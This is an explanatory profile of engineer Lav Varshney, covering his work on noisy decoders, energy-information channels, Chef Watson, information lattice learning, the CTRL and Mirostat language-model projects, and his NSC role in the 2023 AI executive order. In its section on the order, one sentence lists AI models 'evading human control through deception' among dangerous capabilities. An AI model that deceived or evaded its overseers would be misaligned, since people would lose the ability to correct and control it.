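# Lav Varshney: his career in information theory, AI research and policy

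## Who is Lav Varshney, and what did he study at MIT?

Lav R. Varshney is an American electrical engineer who works on information theory and artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 he has directed the AI Innovation Institute at Stony Brook University in New York. The *Stony Brook Faculty Directory* also lists him as chief executive of Kocree, a start-up building AI for creative work, and as chief scientist of Ensaras, which applies AI to wastewater treatment. He also has appointments at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

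| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2004 | B.S., Cornell University |
| 2006 | S.M. (master's degree), MIT |
| 2008 | E.E. (an engineer's degree, between master's and doctorate), MIT |
| 2010 | Ph.D., MIT |
| 2010–13 | Researcher, IBM Thomas J. Watson Research Center |
| 2014–25 | Faculty member, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| 2019–20 | Principal research scientist, Salesforce Research |
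| 2022–23 | White House Fellow, National Security Council staff |
| August 2025 on | Director, AI Innovation Institute, Stony Brook University |

MIT's thesis records list his 2006 and 2010 degrees, and his papers give his address as IBM and later Illinois. The source for his Salesforce title is Stony Brook's biography of him.

As a student, Varshney repeatedly studied how much information a system can store or send when its parts are small, faulty or short of power.

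### Information theory and channel capacity

Information theory is the mathematics of how much information a system can store, compress or send. Claude Shannon, who later taught at MIT, founded it in a 1948 paper. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a source of symbols is. If symbol i appears with probability p(i), the entropy is the sum of p(i) × log₂(1/p(i)), in bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

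A channel is anything that carries symbols from a sender to a receiver and may alter them on the way, such as a radio link or a cable. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, which is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which any coding scheme can send information through it with errors as rare as one likes. For example, a wire that flips 11% of its bits at random has a capacity of 1 − h(0.11), or about half a bit per use, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A sender can therefore get almost 500 bits of message through in 1,000 uses of the wire, with hardly any errors, by coding in long blocks and using the rest for redundancy.

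### How synapses might store information

Varshney's master's thesis, *Optimal Information Storage* (2006), applied the same mathematics to storage by treating a storage system as a channel from the present to the future. *Optimal Information Storage in Noisy Synapses under Resource Constraints* (Varshney, Sjöström and Chklovskii, 2006) extended this approach to the brain's synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. Experimenters had found some puzzling features of synapses in the central nervous system: a typical synapse is noisy, synaptic strengths vary widely, and most of the possible connections between neurons are missing.

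The three researchers looked for the arrangement that stores the most information in a fixed volume of tissue, using the measured relation between a synapse's volume and its strength. In *On optimal information storage in synapses*, Varshney and Chklovskii (2007) made the same argument in terms of channel capacity.

An efficient brain might tolerate noisy synapses because several small, noisy ones can hold more information than one large, reliable one in the same space. The standard formula for a channel with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise illustrates this. Capacity is ½ log₂(1 + S), where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power, so it grows only with the logarithm of the signal. A synapse with S = 255 would hold 4 bits, and one about a quarter as strong, with S = 15, would hold 2. If volume grew in proportion to strength, four of the weaker synapses would fit in roughly the space of the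 stronger one and hold 8 bits in total.

Varshney and his co-authors found that their solutions agreed with existing measurements and yielded new predictions. The agreement is some evidence for the theory, but they built it to account for facts they already knew, and evolution may have favored something other than storage per unit of volume.

### A thesis about imperfect decoders

In his 2010 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Unreliable and resource-constrained decoding*, Varshney studied decoders, the circuits or programs that turn a damaged signal back into a message. He dropped theorists' usual assumptions that a decoder never makes a mistake and never runs short of memory, wire or energy. His advisers were Vivek K Goyal and Sanjoy K. Mitter, according to MIT's record of the thesis.

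He studied five cases: a decoder with costly wiring, one with little memory, one with noisy circuits, one that may fail permanently, and one that must draw energy from the signal it reads. Designing the best circuit under a wiring cost is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the circuits grow. For a system that fails at a random time, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare. The sender can only set a tolerable error rate and send as much data as possible without exceeding it, and Varshney showed that feedback about the system's state does not help.

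### What happens when the decoder makes errors

The noisy-circuit case concerns low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager of MIT discovered in 1960. These are error-correcting codes whose decoder passes messages back and forth on a sparse graph. The sender chooses the transmitted bits so that certain small groups of them always contain an even number of 1s. In the "(3,6)" version, every bit belongs to three groups, every group contains six bits, and half of the transmitted bits are redundant. If noise flips a single bit, its three groups will each contain an odd number of 1s, which the decoder can use to locate the flipped bit.

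Gallager's simplest decoder works in rounds. For each bit in a group, a check node combines the current values of the other five and sends back the value that would make the total even. The bit then sends each check the value it received from the channel, unless the other two checks both contradict that value. With perfect circuits and very long codes, this drives the error rate to zero as long as the channel flips fewer than about 3.95% of the bits. Shannon's limit for a code of this rate is 11%, so this simple decoder tolerates much less noise than is theoretically possible.

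In *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008, journal version 2011), Varshney let every message inside the decoder flip with some small probability as well. His first result is that with one-bit messages and any decoder noise, the final error rate never reaches zero.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the channel is perfect and 0.1% of the decoder's messages flip. A check's report depends on five incoming messages and is itself sent as a sixth, so about 0.6% of reports arrive false. Two false reports overturn a correct bit, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. New errors arise this way in every round, so the decoder never eliminates them all.

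They do stay small. For the (3,6) code, Varshney's figures come out as follows:

| Internal messages flipped | Worst channel the decoder can handle | Errors left if the channel flips 1% of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 3.92% | 0.0014% |
| 0.1% | 3.71% | 0.018% |
| 0.5% | 2.66% | 0.24% |

A decoder that gets one in a thousand internal messages wrong still cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.018%, which is lower than its own internal error rate. Performance declines gradually as the circuits get worse.

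His second result is positive and more surprising. He analyzed a decoder whose messages are real numbers, with larger numbers for greater confidence, and added noise of limited size to each message. On a good enough channel, this decoder's error rate does go to zero, because the correct messages grow each round until the noise hardly affects them. Varshney noted that a cap on message size might be more realistic, and that the result might then fail. Physical circuits do have such a cap, so the first result is probably the better guide to hardware.

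Both proofs rest on density evolution, a method that tracks the average error rate of a family of codes from round to round as their length goes to infinity. Varshney showed that the method still works when the decoder is noisy, because almost every long code in the family performs close to the average. Shashi Chilappagari, an engineer at the chip designer Marvell Semiconductor, told MIT News that the result was "kind of a surprising" one, but that chipmakers would want to test the scheme on codes of a definite length. Other researchers took up the method, and *Analysis and Design of Finite Alphabet Iterative Decoders Robust to Faulty Hardware* (2014) credits Varshney with the framework, which it calls "noisy density evolution".

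The same analysis covers memory chips. Faulty registers can hold data reliably if a faulty (3,6) decoder repeatedly corrects them and the parts are not too noisy. Varshney calculated that such a memory needs at most about 34 times as many components as a plain one. However, either the data come out still in coded form, or the device that reads them must be perfect.

### Sending information and energy together

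Communication engineers normally try to hold transmitted power down. Varshney (2008), in *Transporting information and energy simultaneously*, considered receivers that want the power, such as RFID tags and other devices that scavenge energy from the signals they receive. How much information can a line carry if it must also deliver a minimum average energy B per symbol? In symbols:

C(B) = max I(X;Y), subject to E[b(Y)] ≥ B

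Here X is the symbol sent and Y is the symbol received. I(X;Y) is their mutual information, the number of bits Y provides about X, and b(Y) is the energy Y carries. The sender maximizes I(X;Y) by choosing how often to use each symbol. Varshney proved that C(B) is the highest rate of reliable communication possible under the energy requirement.

The simplest example is a noiseless line on which a 1 carries one unit of energy and a 0 carries none. *On Simultaneous Information and Energy Transmission through Quantum Channels* (Das, Varshney and Madhok, 2023) restates this example before extending the theory to quantum channels. With no energy requirement, the sender conveys the most information, 1 bit per symbol, by using 0s and 1s equally often. This also delivers an average of half a unit of energy per symbol, so a requirement of up to one half doesn't reduce the information rate.

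Beyond one half, the sender has to use more 1s, the stream becomes more predictable, and capacity falls to h(B). If at least 75% of the symbols must be 1s, then

C(0.75) = 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂(4) ≈ 0.81 bits per symbol

which is the entropy of the coin that lands heads three times in four. At 90% the figure is 0.47. At 100% the receiver gets all the power it could want and learns nothing.

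Belhadj Amor and Perlaza (2016), in their review of the field, *Fundamental Limits of Simultaneous Energy and Information Transmission*, credit Varshney with introducing this function. They also explain that the conflict disappears on a channel with Gaussian noise when only the transmitter's average power is limited, because the signals that carry the most information also satisfy any energy requirement the channel can meet. A limit on peak power can bring the trade-off back.

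### Work with his brother, and a paper that is not his

Varshney developed the limited-memory part of the thesis with his twin brother, Kush R. Varshney, an engineer who was also at MIT at the time. Their father, Pramod K. Varshney, is an engineer too and has also written with Lav. In *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008), the brothers give the example of a referee who sees a play imperfectly and must decide whether it was a foul. The best decision depends on what the referee saw, how often that player commits fouls (the prior probability), and how bad a false call is compared with a missed foul.

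No referee remembers a separate foul rate for every player, so the brothers allowed only a small number of categories, K, with one representative rate for each. They then worked out which categories minimize the expected loss from errors. Replacing exact values with a few representative ones is called quantization. When K is large, the extra loss from this rounding falls roughly as 1/K², so halving the number of categories about quadruples it.

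Next they split the players into two groups with identical spreads of foul rates, and supposed that the referee meets one group more often. If the total number of categories is fixed, the referee does best overall by using more of them for the familiar group. The referee then judges the other group more coarsely, and the errors do more harm on average. The referee therefore treats the two groups differently, even without ill will or any difference between the groups themselves.

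The brothers returned to the argument in *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination* (2017), offering it as an alternative to two familiar explanations of racial discrimination in settings such as police arrests. One is that the decision maker has a taste for discriminating, and the other is that the groups really differ.

More errors need not mean harsher treatment, since a referee can also err by missing fouls. Varshney and Varshney found that whether treatment is harsher depends on how bad the referee considers each kind of error. When foul rates are spread evenly, the model produces extra foul calls against the unfamiliar group only if the referee considers a missed foul worse than a false call. If most plays are clean, the referee must consider it worse by an even larger margin. From studies of basketball referees, police searches and hiring, the brothers inferred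 that these decision makers follow a "better safe than sorry" rule.

That inference is shaky. The field studies recorded who was called for a foul but, as the brothers acknowledged, had no independent record of who had committed one, so ordinary prejudice could produce the same numbers. Laboratory work on face recognition supports the model better, because the experimenters know the right answer and people make both kinds of error more often with faces of another race.

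Lav's brother, Kush Varshney, is the sole author of *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which readers sometimes credit to Lav. Kush defined safety as reducing both risk, where the odds of serious harm are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. In his view, standard machine learning deals only with risk, because it minimizes average error. He also matched strategies from other branches of engineering to machine learning, such as having a system decline to make a doubtful prediction and pass the case to a person. The surname and initials make the mistake easy, as does the address on the paper, IBM's Watson research center, where Lav had gone to work after MIT.

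## What AI systems did he help build at IBM, Illinois and Salesforce?

Varshney worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center from 2010 to 2013. According to his profile on nanoHUB, a website for nanotechnology researchers, he led the design and development of Chef Watson, a program that invents recipes. Florian Pinel, Debarun Bhattacharjya, Angela Schörgendorfer, Yi-Min Chee and Varshney's brother Kush worked on it with him.

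### How Chef Watson made a recipe

The team borrowed a definition from psychology, in which a product is creative if knowledgeable people judge it both novel and valuable. In *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), Varshney, Pinel and colleagues argued that many earlier programs fell short because they could not pick out their own good ideas. Harold Cohen's painting program AARON made 150 pictures a night, and Cohen looked through them all to choose five. Douglas Lenat's program AM proposed ideas in mathematics, but most were boring or worthless, and Lenat had to sort them.

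Chef Watson drew on existing recipes (one collection held 25,000), Wikipedia's descriptions of regional cuisines, and databases of the flavor compounds in each ingredient. The user picked a key ingredient, one or more cuisines and a type of dish, such as soup or quiche. The program then produced thousands or millions of ingredient lists. One way to generate such lists is to mutate and recombine existing recipes, much as evolution does with genes.

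Next the program scored each list for novelty, pleasantness and how well the ingredients paired, and ranked the results. This made Cohen's job much shorter, but a person still made the final choice, usually from the top ten. The program also supplied quantities and cooking steps.

The novelty score was Bayesian surprise, which measures how far seeing a new item shifts an observer's beliefs:

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(M|A) × log₂( p(M|A) / p(M) )

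A is the new dish, and M is any dish the observer already knows. p(M) is the weight the observer gives M before encountering A, and p(M|A) is the weight afterwards.

Suppose a diner knows two kinds of dessert, custards (weight 0.9) and fried plantains (0.1). A new dessert arrives whose ingredients are nine times as probable in a plantain dish as in a custard. The weights move to 0.5 each, and the surprise is

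0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

If the ingredients had favored custard by nine to one, the weights would have moved only to 0.99 and 0.01, for a surprise of about 0.10 bits. Bayesian surprise differs from rarity, because very rare ingredients that fit both kinds equally well would score zero.

Pleasantness was harder to estimate because nobody had tasted the new dishes. The team started from 70 human ratings of how pleasant chemical compounds smell and fitted a linear regression that predicts the rating from a few properties of the molecule, such as its complexity and its number of heavy atoms. They then assumed that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a weighted sum of the pleasantness of its parts, which let them estimate it for ingredients and then for whole dishes.

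Seventy data points are a small basis for that. The score also covers only smell, although the team knew that texture, temperature and even the sound of food affect flavor.

### Did it work, and was it the first of its kind?

Varshney and colleagues reported that raters found some of the program's recipes, including one for a Caymanian plantain dessert, more creative than recipes in online collections. Chefs at hotels, restaurants and culinary schools also told the researchers that the program helped them explore new ideas. The paper doesn't give the number of raters or dishes for either result, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

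Stony Brook University's *Varshney Named Inaugural Director of Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute* (2025) makes a much larger claim, calling the IBM system "the first commercially successful generative AI technology". The system was certainly not the first program to generate creative work, since AARON, AM and several composing programs came earlier. *Learning Interpretable Musical Compositional Rules and Traces*, a 2016 paper on the Illinois music program MUS-ROVER, mentions two composing programs from the 1990s, and a computer at Illinois produced a string quartet in 1957.

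The claim therefore depends on whether Chef Watson was "commercially successful". Neither Stony Brook nor the 2013 paper gives any sales, customers or revenue to support that description. The record does show that Chef Watson was an early generative system that professionals tried out.

Recipe generation has since moved to language models, which learn to predict text and can then write it. Varshney co-authored RecipeGPT (2020), which was part of that change. A general chatbot can now write a recipe without a separate model of flavor chemistry.

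### The trade-off between novelty and quality

Varshney returned to the theory after leaving IBM. His University of Illinois group's publications include his *Mathematical Limit Theorems for Computational Creativity* (2019), on how novel a system's products can be if they must also be good. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, cites it as proof that a mathematical limit exists when novelty is measured by Bayesian surprise.

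The problem resembles his earlier one about sending energy and information together. Averaged over all the dishes a system might make, Bayesian surprise equals the mutual information between the new dish and the known ones. The system therefore has to maximize mutual information while keeping average quality above a minimum, as the earlier problem did with energy. A low minimum doesn't reduce the surprise the system can achieve, but a high one restricts it to a narrow set of reliable dishes.

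A limit of this kind binds only a system that is already as good as possible. Anything worse can still gain on both counts.

*CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a way to adjust language models to give more original answers. In human ratings, more original answers tended to be less useful (a correlation of −0.49), and the negative correlation between surprise and usefulness was stronger (−0.64). These results fit the theorem but don't test it, because nobody knows how close the models were to the limit. The adjusted model scored 15.2% higher on a combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness, but the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

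### Learning rules from a loaded die

At Illinois, Varshney and Haizi Yu developed information lattice learning, which grew out of MUS-ROVER and learns human-readable rules from small amounts of data. The mathematician Igor Mineyev worked with them on the underlying theory of symmetry in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (2018), and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote later papers.

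*Information Lattice Learning* (Yu, Evans and Varshney, 2023) explains the method with a loaded die. The first step, projection, groups the faces and adds up the probabilities in each group. Grouping the faces into odd and even gives the rule "odd 60% of the time", while grouping them into 1–4 and 5–6 gives "small 70% of the time".

The second step, lifting, goes back from the rules to a complete die. Many dice obey both rules, so the method picks the most even one, meaning the one whose squared probabilities have the smallest sum. For these two rules the answer works out as follows:

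| Face | Real die | Die rebuilt from the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 10% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 10% | 11.7% |

The rebuilt die is close to the real one on 5 and 6, but the two rules do not distinguish 1 from 3 or 2 from 4. The program looks for a grouping on which the two dice differ. Pairing the faces as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 gives 35%, 35% and 30% on the rebuilt die, against 30%, 40% and 30% on the real one. If no other permitted grouping shows a larger gap, the program adds this rule, drops the small-or-large rule, which is now redundant, and lifts again. It stops when new rules no longer help much.

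Even six faces can be grouped in 203 ways, and the number of groupings grows faster than exponentially with the number of outcomes. The program therefore searches only groupings built from simple operations, such as sorting, taking differences or remainders, shifting and reflecting. These are also the groupings a person can follow. The program also favors low-entropy rules, because "Tom nearly always plays black keys" is easier to remember than a rule that spreads its probability widely.

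Tom is one of two people playing pianos together in a made-up test. He plays only black keys, and Jerry always plays the higher note. Standard clustering methods matched each of the six visible patterns with an overlap of at most 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Information lattice learning recovered all six exactly. However, the researchers chose an example that suits their method, and clustering programs are not designed to find rules like these.

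### What it found in Bach

The main application was music. In *(Re)discovering Laws of Music Theory Using Information Lattice Learning* (2022), Yu, Varshney and colleagues gave the program 370 chorales by J. S. Bach. A "student" component produces the most random music that obeys the rules found so far. A "teacher" component then finds the feature on which this music differs most from Bach's and turns it into the next rule.

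They compared the results with the 75 topics in a music theory review course at Illinois:

| Result | Topics |
|---|---|
| Recovered | 45 |
| Missed: the input lacked the necessary information, such as accents | 7 |
| Missed: deeper patterns over time, such as sonata form | 18 |
| Missed: other topics needing special treatment | 5 |

Yu and colleagues report a score of 66%, which excludes the seven topics the program could not have found. With those topics included, the score is 60%. The program learned about cadences, chord inversions and passing tones, but missed the tonic and dominant functions, which are central to how chords progress.

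It is still impressive for a program with no built-in rules of harmony. But the input already contained some music theory, because it came in MIDI, a digital format that divides each octave into twelve semitones. Dividing the note numbers by 12 and taking the remainders then puts notes an octave apart in the same group.

Some of the rules were new to the researchers' colleagues in the music school. Under textbook rules, a tritone, a tense interval of six semitones, should resolve in certain ways, but the program found that Bach's tritones sometimes move to another dissonance instead. It also suggested "figured soprano", which describes chords from the top note down, whereas the traditional figured bass works from the bottom up. Casey Sokol, a music professor at York University, had developed the same idea independently, which is good evidence that musicians can use it but makes the program's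 discovery less original.

Two-thirds of the music students who did an assignment on interpreting the rules reached the pass mark of 30 out of 50. *Rediscovering music theory*, a news article from Illinois's Coordinated Science Laboratory, reported this as correct answers in a "vast majority" of cases, which is a stronger result than the published figure.

*Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) uses the method to shorten data by dropping chosen kinds of meaning, for instance keeping the rhythm of a piece of music and discarding its pitches. In *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning*, Yu and Varshney (2026) connect the method to standard statistical models and describe some limits. The rules summarize what the data contain, but without further assumptions they do not reveal causes or predict what an intervention would do.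 Rules that depend on many variables can also require a lot of computation. Yu and Varshney now use the method at their music company, Kocree.

### CTRL, a language model with labels

Varshney spent 2019–20 on leave from Illinois as a principal research scientist at Salesforce Research, the business software company's AI laboratory. According to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Lav Varshney* page, he focused on AI ethics, governance and uses of AI for social good. He also worked on language models.

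The first was CTRL, which Varshney released in September 2019 with Keskar, McCann, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher (Keskar et al., 2019). It had 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 140 GB of text in about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. CTRL also used a control code c, a label at the start of the text:

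p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) × p(x₂|x₁, c) × p(x₃|x₁, x₂, c) × …

The labels took almost no work to produce, because they recorded where each training text had come from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening "A knife" and the label for horror, CTRL wrote about a scream and a spider. Given the same opening and the label for reviews, it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and gave it four stars.

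Web addresses also worked as codes. The researchers invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year in it. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

CTRL could also rank the sources (c) most likely to contain a given sentence (x), because by Bayes' rule p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c) × p(c). The rankings were fragile, and removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." was enough to change one. Keskar and colleagues warned that the ranking did not indicate whether a sentence was true.

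*Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) points out a practical drawback of control codes. The model works only with the codes in its training data, so adding others means preparing new data and training again. Later chatbots largely avoided the problem by letting users describe what they want in ordinary sentences.

### Was CTRL the first open model of its size?

Salesforce released CTRL with open weights, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. According to Stony Brook's announcement, Varshney was on the team that released the first billion-parameter language model with open weights.

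At the time, Keskar and colleagues made a smaller claim, that CTRL was the largest language model yet released to the public. They cited OpenGPT-2, a replica of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters, which two researchers at Brown University had released in August 2019. CTRL was slightly larger but came out a few weeks later, so it was not the first.

In a 2024 interview in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Lav Varshney Connects AI Research, Executive Policy, and Public Service," Varshney said he had helped develop "some of the early billion parameter plus language models" and worked on releasing them.

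### Why release it at all?

The release was a deliberate contrast with OpenAI, which in February 2019 had withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. In *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), Varshney, Keskar and Socher explained why they doubted that scientists could regulate themselves.

They mainly argue that the momentum of AI research makes it hard for researchers to judge when to stop. Teams compete to beat the last score on public leaderboards, and when models approach the top, someone introduces a harder test. They also argue that withholding one model may do little, because news that something is possible spurs others to try it.

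They also argued that users matter as much as developers. Farmers used Ford's Model T to run washing machines and saw wood, and users of a pretrained model can likewise retrain its last few layers for a purpose its makers never imagined. Users also inherit the model's biases, since few can afford to retrain all of it. Those biases may even become self-fulfilling, if people come to resemble a biased model's predictions about them. The paper supports these claims with history and sociology but no measurements of AI systems, so it is best read as a set of plausible warnings.

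Before releasing CTRL, the team asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, to review its plan. The team also considered how CTRL might be misused, published a code of conduct, and asked users to report what they did with the model.

This may not have escaped their own criticism. Salesforce still made the decision, and the code of conduct had no legal force. If users will always find purposes that nobody foresaw, that is also a reason for caution, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

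### Mirostat and the right amount of surprise

A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, and a separate procedure chooses one. Always choosing the most likely word tends to produce repetitive loops, so CTRL reduced the score of any word it had already used.

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues took a different approach in *Mirostat* (2020), which they presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. Sourya Basu was at Illinois, and Varshney and Keskar were among the co-authors.

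"Surprise" has a simpler definition here than in Chef Watson. A word with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a word with a one-in-eight chance has a surprise of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise, so a text averaging 3 bits per word has a perplexity of 8, as if the model had chosen each word from eight equally likely options.

A common method, top-k sampling, picks at random from the k most likely words. Basu and colleagues found that with a small k, perplexity falls as the text gets longer and the model starts repeating itself, which they called the boredom trap. With a large k, perplexity rises until the text stops making sense, which they called the confusion trap.

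Mirostat works like a thermostat. The user sets a target for surprise, say 3 bits per word. Before each word, the program estimates how quickly the probabilities fall from the most likely word down, and uses this to choose k. It then picks a word and measures its surprise. If the word carried 5 bits, the program lowers k for the next word, and if it carried fewer than 3, the program raises k.

In tests with a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method kept the average surprise close to any target below about 5 bits. It failed above that because the model's unrestricted output averages only about 5 bits, and removing unlikely words cannot raise the average. Repetition depended almost entirely on the average surprise, whichever sampling method produced the text. Above roughly 2.5 bits, repeated sentences nearly vanished, though individual words still recurred, as they do in human writing.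 Human readers' ratings of fluency, coherence and overall quality supported the method, but the best target may well differ for today's much larger models.

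## What did he do on the National Security Council staff?

Varshney served as a White House Fellow in Washington for a year and a day, starting on August 31, 2022. The program, which President Lyndon B. Johnson founded in 1964, places 11 to 19 people each year with senior White House staff, cabinet secretaries and other top officials. Fellows work full-time for pay and also meet leaders from government and business, according to the President's Commission on White House Fellowships in *2022-2023 White House Fellows* (2022). The commission recommends candidates, and the president selects the fellows.

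Most fellows are not scientists. The White House (2022) announced a class of 15 that included a Navy SEAL officer, a New York police lieutenant, a pediatric dentist and a former city councilman.

Lauren Laws (2024) interviewed Varshney for the University of Illinois in *A Year as a White House Fellow*. He learned of the fellowship through the National Academy of Engineering a few weeks before the deadline. He applied in January 2022 and had regional interviews in March, national interviews around the start of June, and interviews with possible host offices in July. Fellows and offices rank each other, as new doctors and hospitals do in the United States. The National Security Council (NSC) staff was one of the places he wanted.

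There he worked for Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, who had been a White House Fellow about 15 years earlier. Varshney describes a fellow's job as that of a special assistant. He was never a deputy advisor himself, though American Bazaar's *Indian American professor placed at the National Security Council* (2022) and American Kahani's *Professor Lav Varshney Selected as White House Fellow* both reported that he was joining "as Deputy Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology". The mistake probably came from the White House announcement, which listed his placement as "National Security Council, Deputy Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology", meaning the office he would work in.

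### Intelligence briefings and coordination

The NSC staff coordinates security policy across US departments and agencies. Varshney told Issues in Science and Technology that the White House "can't actually do anything", because departments and agencies carry out the policies.

He spent his first few weeks mostly reading intelligence reports, and afterwards he often began his day with them. He spent much of the rest of the day collecting ideas from the agencies, reconciling them, and sending the result back for the agencies to act on. AI took up more of his time after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he also worked a fair amount on wireless policy. He traveled with Neuberger to Chicago and Cincinnati to ask local people how AI was working in water, electricity and transportation systems, and how to keep those systems secure.

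In his interviews Varshney discusses four pieces of work in some detail:

| Work | Official date | His description of his part |
|---|---|---|
| US–EU arrangement on AI research | January 27, 2023 | Worked on the negotiations, then on carrying it out |
| US–India task forces on wireless | June 22, 2023 | Helped drive this part of US–India relations |
| 2023 AI executive order | October 30, 2023 | Contributed "quite significantly" to "certain sections" |
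| 6G principles and ten-country statement | February 26, 2024 (statement) | Drafted the US principles and helped organize the meeting behind them |

Official documents confirm that these things happened, and the White House announcement confirms that he worked in the relevant office. Most of the evidence for what he personally did comes from his own account.

### The executive order and its compute threshold

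President Biden's order was 111 pages long in the White House's format and covered subjects from immigration and jobs to deepfakes. The provision closest to Varshney's research was meant to identify the most powerful AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, calls the models it covers "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons such as biological ones, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

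That definition depends on what a model can do, which is hard to know before anyone has trained it. The order therefore set some provisional numbers, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria:

| Subject to reporting | Threshold |
|---|---|
| An AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
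| A computing cluster in one data center, with fast internal connections | 10²⁰ operations per second |

The Commerce Department had to make developers above these thresholds report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Developers did not need permission to train a model.

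A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

A cluster exactly at its own threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, could do this in a million seconds, just under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, so they would take several weeks.

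Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to capability, which also depends on the data and the training method. As methods improve, equally capable models need less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The much lower threshold for biological models implies that the same amount of compute can be more dangerous in some fields than in others.

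Varshney told Laws that the order addressed how to characterize large models' performance in terms of resources, although this was "very much an open research question". In the *Issues* interview, he said that governments can regulate compute and data but not capabilities, "and yet that's what you care about". He later worked on a theory of how compute and data lead to capabilities.

There is evidence that Varshney contributed to the order while the White House was preparing it, but no good evidence that he wrote the threshold. He did not say in either interview which sections he worked on, and he called himself "only one small piece" of the effort. Biden also signed the order about two months after Varshney's year ended, which left time for others to change the text.

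### What replaced the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (U.S. Code note, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The revocation removed the basis for the reporting requirement.

The nearest federal counterpart in 2026 is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The Congressional Research Service describes the order in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the order invites the developer to give the government 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does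 not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

The newer approach measures capability directly, which is closer to what Varshney says policymakers care about. It also lets officials examine the model itself, whereas the 2023 order gave them only reports. However, testers need a model to test, so they learn about it later than they would from an estimate of compute. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers can also decline to take part. But the government has not relied only on volunteers. According to the same analysis, the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

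### AI research with the European Union

The US State Department and the European Commission signed their arrangement on AI less than five months after Varshney arrived. It provides for joint research on extreme weather and climate, emergency response, health, electric grids and agriculture. The European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023) adds that the two sides hoped to share the results with countries that lacked the means to do such research.

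Varshney was particularly interested in how to share data under different privacy laws, such as the EU's GDPR, which covers personal data in general, and HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. He hoped the governments could work out a "playbook" that private organizations could also use. He also saw the project as a counterweight to authoritarian approaches to AI. On the US side, the project involved getting the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the weather and ocean agency NOAA to work together.

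The official announcements match his account of the research fields but contain little about how to solve the data problem. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) mentions research on "privacy protecting technologies" but gives no details.

In April 2024 the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) reported "substantial progress by defining critical milestones" in several of the fields. After 14 months, this was progress in planning more than in research. Science|Business reported at the time that the council, which oversaw this cooperation, might not meet again. It is unclear what has happened to the arrangement since then.

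### Principles for 6G

6G is the generation of mobile networks due to follow 5G. On April 21, 2023, the NSC staff held a one-day meeting about it at the National Science Foundation (NSF), with speakers from government, industry and universities. Dohler, a panelist, wrote in *White House 6G* that the NSC released its 6G principles afterwards. Varshney says he drafted these principles, and this is his clearest claim of authorship about the year.

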